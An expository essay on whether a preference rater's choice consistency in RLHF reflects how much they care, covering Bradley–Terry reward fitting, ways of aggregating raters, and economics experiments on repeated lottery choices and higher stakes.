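# Does a preference rater's choice consistency show how much they care?

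## How a learned reward turns consistency into weight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. A developer shows someone a prompt and two candidate answers, and the person picks the better one. Researchers call this person an annotator, labeller or preference rater. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, which scores each answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

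When shown the same pair of answers twice, some raters nearly always make the same choice and others often switch. The standard formula for fitting a reward turns consistent choices into a large difference in reward and inconsistent choices into a small one, so a consistent rater can end up with more influence over the finished system than an inconsistent rater who holds the opposite view. Whether that is justified depends on why the rater is consistent. She may care more about the outcome, but she may also know the subject better, be more decisive, or be picking the longer answer every time to get through the job.

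### From picks to rewards

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or how much the rater cared.

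Developers usually convert such labels into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of answers a and b. The assumption is that a rater picks a over b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula therefore makes the reward gap equal to the log-odds of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of picking a divided by the chance of picking b. A gap of 0 goes with a 50% chance of picking a, a gap of 1 with 73%, a gap of 2.94 with 95% and a gap of 4.6 with 99%. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. For a chatbot, the developer typically takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and adjusts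 the whole network until its scores fit the labels. The labels determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every reward would leave every probability the same.

Developers rarely ask the same person about the same pair twice, so a rater's consistency affects the learned reward mainly through her choices on similar pairs. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, using features that many answers share. The fitted reward for concision will be larger if a rater picks the more concise answer in 95 comparisons out of 100 than if she picks it in 60. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, makes the general point that larger differences in utility push choice probabilities towards 0 or 1, so a fitted reward carries information about strength even though raters only say which answer is better. It also warns that the usual fitting method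 may fail to recover the true probabilities when each pair has only a single yes-or-no label.

### Stakes and noise in one number

A rater's choice depends on more than the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula suggests. A fuller version is

P(a over b) = σ(w·g/λ).

The letter g stands for the gap between the two options as this rater values them, on a scale where each rater's worst option in the set counts as 0 and best as 1. It measures strength of preference within one person. The letter w stands for intensity, or how much the outcome matters to her compared with how much it matters to other raters. The letter λ stands for noise, meaning anything that makes her answer vary while the options and her values stay the same, such as misreading a sentence or losing focus.

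If the gap g between two options, a rater's stakes w and her noise λ all equal 1, she picks her preferred option 73% of the time. Doubling her stakes to w = 2 raises this to 88%, and so does halving her noise to λ = 0.5 while w stays at 1. More choices can't distinguish the two cases, because both give the same probability for every pair of options. Her choices can reveal only the ratio w/λ, which sets how sharply they depend on the gap. This ratio is her consistency parameter, usually written β.

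Economists' models of choice have the same property. Heiss, in the *Stata Journal*, points out that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the analyst has to set the scale by convention. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that the scale is commonly set to 1, but cautions that although data cannot fix the scale, this "does not mean that it does not exist". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from AI training. Doubling a simulated rater's noise is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, and a pair the rater labelled correctly 90% of the time is then labelled correctly 75% of the time.

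Setting every rater's noise term to 1 does no harm when all raters are equally noisy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) models each rater's choice probability using the utility gap divided by a noise term, then sets that term to 1 "for simplicity", while still allowing utilities of any size. But if two real raters differ in noise and an analyst sets both terms to 1, the difference in noise is treated as a difference in utilities. The less noisy rater is assigned larger utilities and so seems to care more.

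Papers that give each rater a separate β seldom interpret it as caring. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats it as the rater's rationality, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as commitment to the task, with 0 for someone who labels at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates β along with the reward and treats it as competence. These are guesses about why some raters choose more consistently than others. They may be good guesses for a given task, but the choices alone can't confirm them.

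### Two raters, three totals

Suppose rater A picks a over b 95% of the time, and rater B picks b over a 73% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.94 in favour of a and 0.99 in favour of b. There are at least three ways to combine them into one reward gap.

The usual method is to pool the labels. If both raters label equally often, the share of labels that favour a is the average of 95% and 27%, or 61%. The log-odds of 61% are 0.45, so the pooled reward puts a ahead by 0.45.

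Another method fits a reward to each rater separately and averages the results. Rater A's reward gap is 2.94 and rater B's is −0.99, so the average puts option a ahead by 0.97, more than twice its lead under the previous method.

The remaining way is to put both raters on the same scale before averaging, so that each rater's best and worst options are 1 apart. With only two options, a is A's best and b is her worst, so her gap is 1. B prefers b, so B's gap is −1. The average is 0, which is a tie.

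The data are the same each time, and the totals differ because each method gives a different answer to the question of how much A's extra steadiness should count. The differences grow as A becomes steadier, with B left as he is:

| How often A picks a | Gap from pooled labels | Gap from averaging separate fits | Gap after a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0 |
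| 99.9% | 0.55 | 2.96 | 0 |

The pooled gap levels off because pooling averages probabilities, and a probability cannot exceed 1. However strongly A feels, and however little noise there is in her answers, the most she can do is cast every label for a, which brings the pooled gap to only 0.55. A rater's net contribution, counted in votes, is her share of labels for one option minus her share for the other, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of a vote for A and 0.46 of a vote for B. Pooling therefore gives the steadier rater more weight, and it takes about two raters like B to offset one like A, but no rater can contribute more than one full vote.

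Averaging separate fits has no such ceiling, because log-odds are unbounded. It takes three raters like B to offset A if she picks a 95% of the time, and seven if she picks it 99.9% of the time. If she always picks a, the Bradley–Terry fit for her alone has no finite answer, because a larger gap always fits her labels slightly better. The developer then has to penalize large rewards, and A's weight depends on how severe the penalty is and how many labels she gave. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes an efficient way to get a separate reward for each rater, by mixing the same few basic reward functions in different proportions. Averaging such rewards directly keeps each person's β in the total, while converting each reward to a ranking first removes it.

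The common scale gives a full vote to a rater who leans towards a by 51% to 49%, even though the lean may be sampling noise. It also assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, which is as much an assumption about w as any other.

Pooling labels still caps each rater's influence when there are more than two answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, shows that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score in an idealised setting, with unlimited data and a reward free to take any value for each answer. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Each rater contributes a probability to this score, so each has at most one vote. But the limit applies to each label, so a rater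 who labels twice as many pairs has twice the influence. Real reward models, which must generalise from sparse data, also need not respect the limit exactly.

The size of the reward gap, as well as its direction, affects the next stage of training. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With training strength set to 1, a gap of 0 leaves the odds of the system answering a rather than b unchanged, the pooled gap of 0.45 multiplies them by about 1.6, and the gap of 0.97 multiplies them by about 2.7.

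### From repeated answers to a choice probability

Researchers who want to measure consistency directly ask the same question again and count how often the answer is the same. To compare such figures with the Bradley–Terry formula, one has to convert them into choice probabilities. If a rater picks a with probability p each time, she picks a twice with probability p² and b twice with probability (1 − p)². So

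agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Rater A, at 95%, would repeat her choice 90.5% of the time, and rater B, at 73%, about 61% of the time. The lowest possible agreement rate is 50%, which is the rate for someone who tosses a coin. The agreement rate also gives p = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1), where p is now the chance of picking whichever option the rater tends to favour.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer on 51 of the 75, or 68.0%, which converts to p = 0.80 and log-odds of 1.39. Agreement was 73.9% (p = 0.85) where a participant had at first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (p = 0.71) where they had called it slightly better.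 With so few people the difference could be chance, but because of it the study used only the "much better" judgments to test its reward models, which gave the less consistent judgments a weight of zero. The conversions are approximate because participants could also call the answers about the same, and doing so on the second visit counted as changing sides.

The conversion rests on two assumptions. One is that the repeats are independent, meaning that the first answer doesn't affect the second. Someone who remembers her earlier answer and sticks to it will look steadier than she is. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, gave 204 people 100 choices between lotteries and found no sign that a choice depended on the one immediately before it. But his test assumed that people carried nothing over between the two showings of a pair, fifty choices apart, which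 is the same assumption the conversion needs. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that people's choices became more consistent with repetition, which suggests that p can change while the experimenter is trying to measure it.

The other assumption is that p is the same for every pair. If it varies, the formula overstates the average, because easy pairs raise agreement by more than hard pairs lower it. For example, a rater who is certain about half the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest has an average p of 0.75 and an agreement of 75%, but the formula converts that agreement to a p of 0.85.

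Even when both assumptions hold, the figure can be read in more than one way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose that companies check their raters by showing them the same pair twice. Their formula for the agreement between a rater and an expert reduces to p² + (1 − p)² when both labels come from one careful rater, where p is her probability of choosing a given response. But they use a different model for repeated pairs, in which a rater who is paying attention nearly always repeats her answer and one who is not chooses at random with equal odds. If an attentive rater never changes her mind, 68% agreement means that she attended to only 36% of the pairs. Under the first formula, the same 68% describes a rater who attended to every pair and had an 80% chance of choosing one particular response each time. A company that relied on the repeated-pair model might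 therefore dock an attentive rater's pay because her pairs were close.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how household members and others would like robots to act, goes straight from repeated answers to weight.

 

Its participants answered the same 20 scenarios repeatedly, and each person's consistency served directly as their weight in the total. This was meant to reduce the influence of careless and accidental answers while keeping real differences of taste. But a participant who found two robot actions about equally good would also get less weight.

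### Finding an answer and counting interests

Whether A should outweigh B depends on what the combined reward is for. Halpern and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the raters are all judging the same thing, such as whether a summary is accurate, so their conflicting labels are noisy estimates of one correct answer, and combining them is an estimation problem. In the second, the raters want different things, so no answer is correct for everyone. Combining their labels then settles whose wishes prevail, and the aim is welfare, with each person's interests counted.

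Under the estimation aim, there is a good case for giving reliable raters more weight, and even for using the log-odds that separate fits produce as the weights. Suppose that on questions with known answers, A was right 95% of the time and B 73%, and they now disagree about a new question. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that A is right are 19 to 2.7, or about 7 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is A's log-odds minus B's. This argument requires knowing how often each rater is right. Self-consistency measures how often a rater gives the same answer again, so a rater with a firm misconception scores as well on it as an expert. Crowd agreement, the rate of siding with most other raters, doesn't establish accuracy either, since a crowd can share a misconception.

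Under the welfare aim, the noise in a person's answers has no obvious bearing on how much her interests should count. The welfare aim depends on w, but choices reveal only w/λ. An old argument supports using the ratio anyway. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that the smallest difference a person can notice could serve as a common unit for comparing utility between people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) take up this suggestion in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. In an earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they derive a rule for adding up utilities that weights each person by the inverse of that smallest noticeable difference.

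In the notation used for A and B, this is equivalent to weighting by β. If a person counts as noticing a gap when she picks the better option at least 75% of the time, the smallest gap she notices is 1.1 × λ/w, and its inverse is proportional to w/λ. A's smallest noticeable gap is 0.37 of the full range. B picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is the full range, just below the threshold. A therefore gets about three times B's weight, as she does when someone averages separate fits. The argument is valid if one just-noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. Choice data can't be used to test that premise, and it seems doubtful when the finer discrimination comes from practice or a quiet room.

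Comparisons within one person are more reliable, because w is the same on both sides and cancels. If A picks a over b 95% of the time and c over d 60% of the time, and her noise is the same for both pairs, then the gap between a and b is about seven times the gap between c and d. But her noise can still differ between pairs. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the corrected version both times, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two corrections the same importance, even though the spelling error is trivial and raters choose consistently because it is so easy to see.

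Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 valuations. A model trained on these valuations predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on picks alone. This is good evidence that picks leave out part of what people can report about how strongly they prefer an answer. It does not settle how to compare strength of preference between people, which Whitfill and Slocum do not attempt. They aim to serve a single preference, the developer's, and propose dividing each rater's valuations by that rater's own spread, which removes any difference in how much the raters care overall.

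### What could make a rater consistent or inconsistent

*How Humans Help LLMs* names exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add that some raters have no opinion until the question makes them produce one. The table lists these with the other possible causes, some of which can occur together. For example, a rater may care a great deal about a question and also see strong reasons on both sides, in which case her stakes and her ambivalence have opposite effects on her consistency.

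| Candidate cause | What it would change in σ(w·g/λ) | Effect on repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes: the outcome matters a lot to the rater | w rises; λ may fall too, if she tries harder | More consistent |
| A clear difference between the options | g is large | More consistent |
| Expertise | λ falls | More consistent |
| Attention | λ falls | More consistent |
| Decisiveness: a habit of settling firmly on an answer, whatever the question | λ falls | More consistent |
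| Satisficing: using an easy rule, such as picking the longer answer, to finish the task, often when tired | The rule replaces g | More consistent |
| Memory of the earlier answer | Nothing; the second answer copies the first | More consistent |
| Closely matched options, or indifference, where the two are equally good | g is near or at 0 | Less consistent |
| Ambivalence: strong reasons on both sides | g shifts with the reasons that come to mind | Less consistent |
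| Incomparability: neither option is better, and they are not equal | No single g exists | Less consistent |
| Fatigue or inattention, with no rule to fall back on | λ rises | Less consistent |
| No opinion before the question came | The rater makes up g on the spot | Less consistent |

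## Repeated lottery choices: consistency within one person

Under the formula σ(w·g/λ), a person chooses more consistently as the gap between two options widens. Economists have tested this mostly with lotteries, because an experimenter can change a prize or a probability by a known amount and ask again.

### From a five-cent bet to a scale of utility

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports an early experiment of this kind. The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, according to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Each subject saw a poker hand and a prize, and decided whether to roll five dice against the hand. A subject who beat the hand won the prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and one who didn't lost 5 cents. Subjects knew the odds and faced the same bets repeatedly.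 They accepted gradually more often as the bet improved, rather than switching from always refusing to always accepting at a particular prize.

Mosteller and Nogee took a subject to be indifferent to a bet when he accepted it half the time. They applied expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. Suppose a bet gives a subject one chance in three of winning 12 cents and otherwise loses him 5 cents, and he accepts it half the time. Then ⅓ × u(12¢) + ⅔ × (−1) = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2 for him. Bets at other odds give other points on his utility curve.

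Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, turned the link between frequency and utility into a definition. A function u measures a person's utility if, for any four options,

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

The Bradley–Terry model fits this definition, but so does any other rule in which the choice probability rises with the utility gap. The definition also implies a condition that researchers can check without estimating utilities. If P(a over b) is at least P(c over d), then P(a over c) must be at least P(b over d), because the utilities satisfy u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Davidson and Marschak (1958) call this the quadruple condition in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*.

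They also point out that the definition fails when people always make the same choice, such as taking 6 cents over 5 cents or a large sum over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition makes the two gaps equal, which is absurd. Choice frequencies can measure a gap only if the person sometimes picks the other option.

### Predicting inconsistency on new pairs

Researchers have to estimate utilities from choices, which can make the test circular. The usual models assume that people choose more consistently when the options differ more in utility, so utilities fitted to a set of choices will tend to show that pattern in the same choices, even if the person tossed a coin each time.

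In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by estimating each person's utilities from some lottery pairs and using them to predict inconsistency on others, as two of them, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, had done in earlier experiments. In the paper's first experiment, 103 students in Zurich chose once from each of 20 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each student's risk aversion. From that estimate they calculated the difference in utility, for that student, between the two lotteries in each of another 37 pairs. The students chose from each of these 37 pairs four times, with other questions in between.

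The students were more consistent on pairs with larger estimated gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. The gap was a much worse predictor of one student's consistency on one pair, explaining only about 5% of the variation. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a score based on four choices is coarse and the estimates of risk aversion are rough. Still, a single rater's consistency on a single pair is weak evidence of how strongly she prefers one option.

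### People who vary on purpose

Most models treat a changed answer as an accident: the person misjudged an option, or her mood shifted. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people change their answers because they want to. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2017.)

Their 80 subjects, undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between lotteries that paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. The ten pairs of lotteries were of three kinds. In three pairs, one lottery dominated the other, meaning it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. In three "easy" pairs, one lottery was clearly better without dominating. In four "hard" pairs, neither was obviously better. In one hard pair, the choice was between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens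 and a lottery that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

In one part of the experiment, subjects saw each pair three times, far apart, and were not told about the repeats. Of the 80 subjects, 90% changed their answer on at least one pair. In a later part, subjects saw seven of the pairs three times in a row and knew this from the instructions, but 71% still gave different answers on at least one pair. Nearly all the variation in both parts was on hard pairs.

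Agranov and Ortoleva argue that accidents do not explain the second result well. A person's mood should not change between one showing and the next, and subjects answered the later showings of hard pairs in about two seconds, which suggests that they were not weighing the options again. Subjects could also pay one token, or 5 cents, to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. At the end, the experimenters asked subjects why they had given different answers to the same pair when it was shown several times in a row. Of the 52 who had done so and whose replies two coders classified the same way, 41 (79%) said it was deliberate. Six said they had changed their minds, one said they were indifferent, and nobody called it a mistake. One subject wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try." Most of the deliberate group mentioned hedging or spreading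 risk.

The experiment paid out on only one randomly chosen round from these parts, so subjects could not diversify their winnings across rounds. A subject who chose lottery A twice and lottery B once gave herself a two-thirds chance of getting A if one of those rounds was drawn. Under expected utility theory, the value of such a mix is the weighted average of the values of A and B, which cannot exceed the value of the better lottery. People who strictly prefer the mix must value lotteries in some other way.

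In one theory that Agranov and Ortoleva consider, people are unsure how cautious to be and judge each lottery by its lowest valuation. Suppose A is worth $4 from a bold point of view and $2 from a cautious one, while B is worth $2 from the bold view and $4 from the cautious one. Each lottery's lowest valuation is $2. A half-and-half mix of the two is worth between $2 and $4 from either point of view, so its lowest valuation is higher. This person therefore has a reason to vary her answers, and her inconsistency is not the kind of noise that λ represents. A Bradley–Terry fit would still treat her like someone who was indifferent or careless.

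To test whether small stakes explained the variation, Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 students at the California Institute of Technology the hard pair described above three times in a row, with payoffs ten times as large, making the better outcome $45. Half of the students varied their answers, compared with 45% on the same question in the main experiment. This shows that people can still deliberately vary their answers when the prizes are larger, but with only 26 people, from a different university, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of stakes. In two similar tests without lotteries, 16 of 47 students varied their answers when choosing between payments on different dates, and 24 of 57 did when choosing how to divide money among three people.

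### The reply: gaps and coins

Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that differences in expected utility did little to predict who varied their choices once they controlled for whether a pair was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the hard label already reflects the size of the gap between the lotteries. The average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by no more than 7.25 in the hard ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the pairs using a pilot study, in which people answered the easy ones quickly and alike, and the hard ones slowly and with an even split. A small gap would be expected to produce slow, divided answers.

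The Zurich experiment used 37 pairs to fix this. Seven came from Agranov and Ortoleva, and the other 30 filled in the missing range. Students varied their choices on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1% of the easy ones, so inconsistency fell gradually as the gap grew. In an analysis of only the original seven pairs, adding the hard label more than halved the estimated effect of the gap. This supports the objection, but it does not show that the gap is all that matters, because the new pairs had no label of their own whose effect could be compared with the gap's.

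The same experiment tested whether students were inconsistent because they were deliberately mixing their choices. After the repeated choices, students saw each pair again and chose an urn holding four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries. For example, an urn with three balls for A and one for B matched choosing A three times out of four. Students chose a mixed urn in 945 of 3,811 cases, and the mix matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those.

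An exact match is a demanding standard, because even someone who wanted an even mix and chose at random each time would pick A exactly twice in four tries only 37.5% of the time. For the mixes that students chose, such randomizing would produce a match in about 40% of cases, far above 15%. The full counts also weaken the idea that people had been mixing all along. In 61% of the cases where a student chose a mixed urn, she had earlier given the same answer all four times. Students who had varied their answers later chose an unmixed urn about half the time.

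A further experiment offered 221 people online a coin flip at various prices. They took it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost 10 to 50 pence. Fifty-six people, or 25% of the sample, paid for it at least once. This 25% is the figure to compare with Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%, because the 4.5% is a share of choices rather than people. In both experiments, a sizeable minority would sometimes pay to randomize, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that few did so often.

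The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Agranov and Ortoleva have shown that many people vary their answers on purpose when they know a question is about to repeat. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this, but note that announcing the repeats may itself lead people to think variation is expected. In the experiments for their reply, they spread the repeats out and didn't draw attention to them. Inconsistency varied with the utility gap between the options and mostly did not match any mix that people chose openly. Of the online participants who had noticed the repeats, 84% later said they had tried to be consistent.

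A company that repeats pairs without warning the rater is closer to the second setting, so it has more reason to read a changed choice as a sign that the rater sees little difference between the two answers, or as noise. If it announces the repeats, some raters may deliberately pick each answer once.

### Easy and hard comparisons with the same gap

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not fit pairs in which one lottery dominates the other. People choose very consistently in these pairs, even if the gap is tiny. Only 4 of the 103 Zurich students ever varied their choice when repeatedly offered a certain 103 tokens or a certain 98.

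Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer an explanation. They propose that a comparison is easy when the gap in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options are:

ease of comparison rises with |u(a) − u(b)| / d(a, b),

where d measures dissimilarity. For two lotteries, one can find d by lining up the outcomes of each from worst to best and averaging the differences in utility at each position, ignoring which lottery is ahead. The numerator is the same average with pluses and minuses allowed to cancel. If one lottery is at least as good at every position, nothing cancels and the ratio is 1, its maximum. If each lottery is far ahead at some positions and far behind at others, most of the difference cancels and the ratio is close to 0. The person then has to weigh large advantages against large disadvantages.

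The table shows this measure for the seven pairs that Agranov and Ortoleva used in both parts of their experiment, calculated as if every token were equally valuable. The last column gives the share of subjects who varied their choices when the repeats were far apart.

| Payoffs in tokens, each equally likely | Gap | Dissimilarity | Ratio | Subjects who varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 for certain, or 98 for certain | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0% |
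| 23, 23, 30, 30, or 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 15.5 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 85 for certain, or 12, 14, 16, 96 | 50.5 | 56 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 16, 16, 94, 94, or 38, 38, 38, 77 | 7.25 | 29.25 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 6, 84, 105, 200, or 54, 60, 117, 135 | 7.25 | 37.25 | 0.19 | 48% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90, or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 34 | 0.16 | 45% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81, or 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 51% |

No subject varied when choosing between 103 and 98 tokens, but 45% varied when choosing between a lottery paying 10 or 90 tokens and one with middling prizes. The gap between the options was almost the same in both choices, at 5 and 5.5 tokens. The ratio, unlike the gap, distinguishes the two choices.

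Seven pairs are too few to establish the measure, but Shubatt and Yang tested it on large sets of repeated choices between lotteries, between payments at different times and between goods with several features. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the comparisons with the hardest tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. Closeness to indifference explained only part of this difference.

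Their rule is one of what economists call moderate utility models, in which the probability of choosing a over b depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the two options. In the notation σ(w·g/λ), this gives every pair its own λ, even when the same person makes all the choices in the same state of mind. Debreu's definition doesn't allow λ to vary between pairs, so applying it to the table would make the 5-token gap between 103 and 98 at least as large as the 50.5-token gap two rows below.

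### What one person's consistency can show

One person's consistency is evidence of how strong her preferences are only when the comparisons involve similar tradeoffs and she is not varying her answers on purpose. In that case, she probably has the stronger preference in the pair she answers more consistently.

For a rater's consistency to show how much she cares, she must also have been able to make mistakes. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, illustrate this with a choice between square barcodes that each pay one euro for every black square they contain. With no time to look, a person can only guess. With unlimited time, she counts the squares and always takes the best barcode, whether it pays one euro more than the next best or fifty. Her errors become rarer as the difference grows only when she has had time for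 a partial look. A rater who has all the time she needs may therefore be perfectly consistent about things that hardly matter to her.

Two people's consistency can differ for reasons that can be held fixed when comparing one person's choices. One person may choose more noisily than the other, or be closer to indifference on more of the pairs. People also differ in their taste for mixing. In the Zurich experiment, the students who varied most in the repeated choices also tended to choose the most evenly mixed urns, with a correlation of 0.78.

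Even if two people were alike in all these respects, their utilities would have no common unit, because the analyst sets each person's scale by convention. Davidson and Marschak accordingly define utility "for a given subject". Mosteller and Nogee fixed the unit by giving the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1 for every subject. This is harmless when predicting which bets one guardsman will accept, but adding his utilities to a Harvard student's would assume that losing 5 cents mattered equally to both.

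## Experiments that raise the pay: do higher stakes make choices less noisy?

If people choose more consistently when they care more, raising the stakes should make their choices more consistent. Experimenters can test this without comparing one person's utility with another's, by varying the same person's pay or by randomly assigning people to different pay levels. In the formula σ(w·g/λ), higher pay raises w.

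### Why higher stakes should help

The theory of rational inattention predicts that higher stakes will reduce errors. It assumes that people can find out which option is better, but that doing so takes effort, so they stop when further effort is no longer worth it. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, credit Matějka and McKay (2015) with using this theory to justify the logit curve, the σ in the Bradley–Terry model.

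In the simplest case, one of two options is worth w·g more than the other, and the person starts with no idea which. She decides how much to find out, and so how likely she is to choose correctly. Call that probability p. The information she needs is ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 for a guess and 0.69 for certainty. If each unit of information costs her λ, she chooses p to maximize

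p·w·g − λ·[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

At the best p, the derivative is zero, so w·g = λ·ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives p = σ(w·g/λ). The noise term λ now measures the effort each unit of information takes. When doubled stakes raise her accuracy from 73% to 88%, she acquires about three times as much information.

An older model gives the same formula without any change in effort, by adding a random error of fixed size to the utility of each option. Larger payoffs widen the gap between the options while the error stays the same, so people make fewer mistakes. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from choices alone, but records of how long people look at the options can help.

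Higher stakes could also have no effect. In *An Optimizing Neuroeconomic Model of Discrete Choice*, Woodford (2014) attributes random choice to noise in mental processing and assumes that people make the best use of a limited capacity. If that capacity is fixed, multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the best way to use it, so accuracy should stay the same.

### Judging the length of lines

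In most choice experiments, the experimenter doesn't know which option the participant prefers, so can't count mistakes. Duffy and Smith solved this by paying people according to the length of the line they chose. Their 119 participants each made 120 choices between two lines. The lines were between 5.6 and 14.9 cm long, and the two differed by between half a millimetre and 1.9 cm. Only one line was visible at a time, but participants could switch between them as often as they liked. The longest possible line paid $10 in half the choices and $20 in the other half.

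Participants chose the longer line more often as the difference in length grew. In 17 of 18 versions of the analysis, the logit curve fitted their choices better than the main alternative, which assumes normally distributed errors. Rational inattention predicts a logit curve, but so do other models.

The higher pay rate did not improve accuracy. Participants switched between the lines slightly more often and took slightly longer, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point. If a fixed error in utility had caused the mistakes, doubling the pay should have raised accuracy on a fairly difficult pair from 73% to 88%. The mistakes more likely came from misjudging the lengths, which a larger payoff can reduce only if people look more carefully.

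The experiment was a weaker test of whether effort helps because participants made little extra effort. Response times rose by less than 2%. Only one of the 60 choices at each rate counted for payment, so even on the pairs that differed most, choosing the wrong line cost an average of about 3 cents at the lower rate and 7 cents at the higher one. Duffy and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the pay was too low or whether effort doesn't improve accuracy in this task.

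### Puzzles with a month's income at stake

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the pay much further. They offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a randomly chosen bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

People tend to get these questions wrong. In one, a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the tempting answer is 10. In others, participants had to judge how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, given that few women have it, or choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. These last two kinds of question each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

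| Task | Correct at standard bonus | Change at 100 times the bonus (percentage points) | Increase in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |
| Rare-condition problem, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 47% |
| Rare-condition problem, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 52% |
| Card problem, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 30% |
| Card problem, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 28% |

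Only the improvement in the first row is statistically distinguishable from zero. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number, and the number influenced their estimates about equally at both bonus levels. Across all tasks, the larger bonus raised response times by 39%. The results rule out all but small improvements on the abstract problems, but on the intuitive rare-condition problem the true gain could be up to 18 points.

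Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder does not easily provide it. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering correctly. They also say the results cast doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of these biases.

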